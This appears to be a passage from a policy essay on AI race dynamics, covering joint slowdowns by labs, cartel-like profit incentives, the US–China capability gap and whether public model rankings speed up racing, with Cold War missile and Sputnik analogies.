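Governments could set the pace of AI development themselves, through rules that apply to every company. Companies might also slow down without any agreement, by watching and responding to one another. But that depends on the same information a cartel needs to catch members who cheat, so a scale good enough to verify a slowdown would also help companies restrict competition for profit.

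Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula suggests a way to tell whether firms are slowing down together for safety or for profit. If α is 2 and β is 1, two equally advanced firms each earn about 10% more when both advance by 0.1. Slowing down costs them money, so they would do it only to avoid a disaster. If α were 1 and β were 2, the same advance would cut both firms' profits by about 10%, and they would gain from slowing down even if AI were perfectly safe. Fudenberg and Koh assume the first case. Regulators would need to check whether it holds, using evidence on prices and profits, before accepting safety as the reason for a joint slowdown.

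Foreign competition is the other common objection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful rivals. It describes a similar trade-off for countries, especially if they think others aren't taking comparable measures. If American labs held back and Chinese labs didn't, the lead could pass to companies outside the agreement.

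The measured gap shows roughly how long Chinese labs would take to catch up if American labs slowed or stopped. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, or about 9 points at the recent pace. If American labs stopped and Chinese labs kept gaining 14 points a year, the gap would close in eight months. If American labs halved their pace instead, it would take 16 months. It might take longer if Chinese labs progress partly by learning from American releases, and less time if they have better models than they have released.

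These figures support a limited slowdown more than an open-ended one. A lead of 9 points eventually runs out, and an international agreement could allow a slowdown to last longer. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies. If so, the two countries could keep holding back without trusting each other's intentions, but only if the risk is high enough and each can see the other's progress in time.

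### Do public rankings speed up the race?

Critics could argue that rankings make labs race harder because the labs, their investors and their customers can see who is behind. Defenders could answer that accurate scores prevent labs from racing against an imagined rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe Cold War episodes that fit each argument.

In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their production of long-range missiles. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. An accurate public count might have slowed the build-up. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth, and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

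Accurate information about a rival's lead sped up the space race after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The US government had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme low priority. After the launch made the Soviet lead public, the government revived the programme and put a satellite into orbit within four months.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, and both concern governments with military aims, so they are weak evidence about AI companies. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han involves an AI race and shows that players respond to a rival's risky choices. It can't settle the question either, because a test of rankings would need to compare players who could see their rival's position with players who couldn't, and the experiment didn't do this.

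Release timing is weak evidence that a measured lead makes labs race. OpenAI responded to Fable 5.2 with a model of its own within eight days, but that model must have been nearly ready already. OpenAI could also test Fable 5.2 itself as soon as Anthropic released it, without waiting for Epoch AI's score. A public ranking probably adds little to what labs already know about each other's released models. It may matter more to customers, investors and governments, who can't run hundreds of tests and may put pressure on a lab that appears to be behind.

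A ranking of released models can correct exaggerated claims about those models, including a lab's claims about its own lead. But the false alarms most likely to make labs rush are about what a rival has in-house, and the ranking can't correct those.

How a ranking presents small gaps could also matter. Headlines about a new leader present a difference of less than a point as a defeat for another lab. With error bars, many of these changes would appear as ties. A known tie is the most dangerous situation possible in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, two firms can slow down together from that position. The second model seems closer to the situation of AI labs because they earn profits over many releases, so error bars are probably worth showing for safety as well as accuracy.

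A direct test would compare how long each lab tests a new model just after a ranking has put a rival ahead with how long it tests one at other times. Outsiders don't have the dates to do this. Even with them, they would have few cases to compare, because the leading company has changed 11 times, several of them by margins too small to measure.
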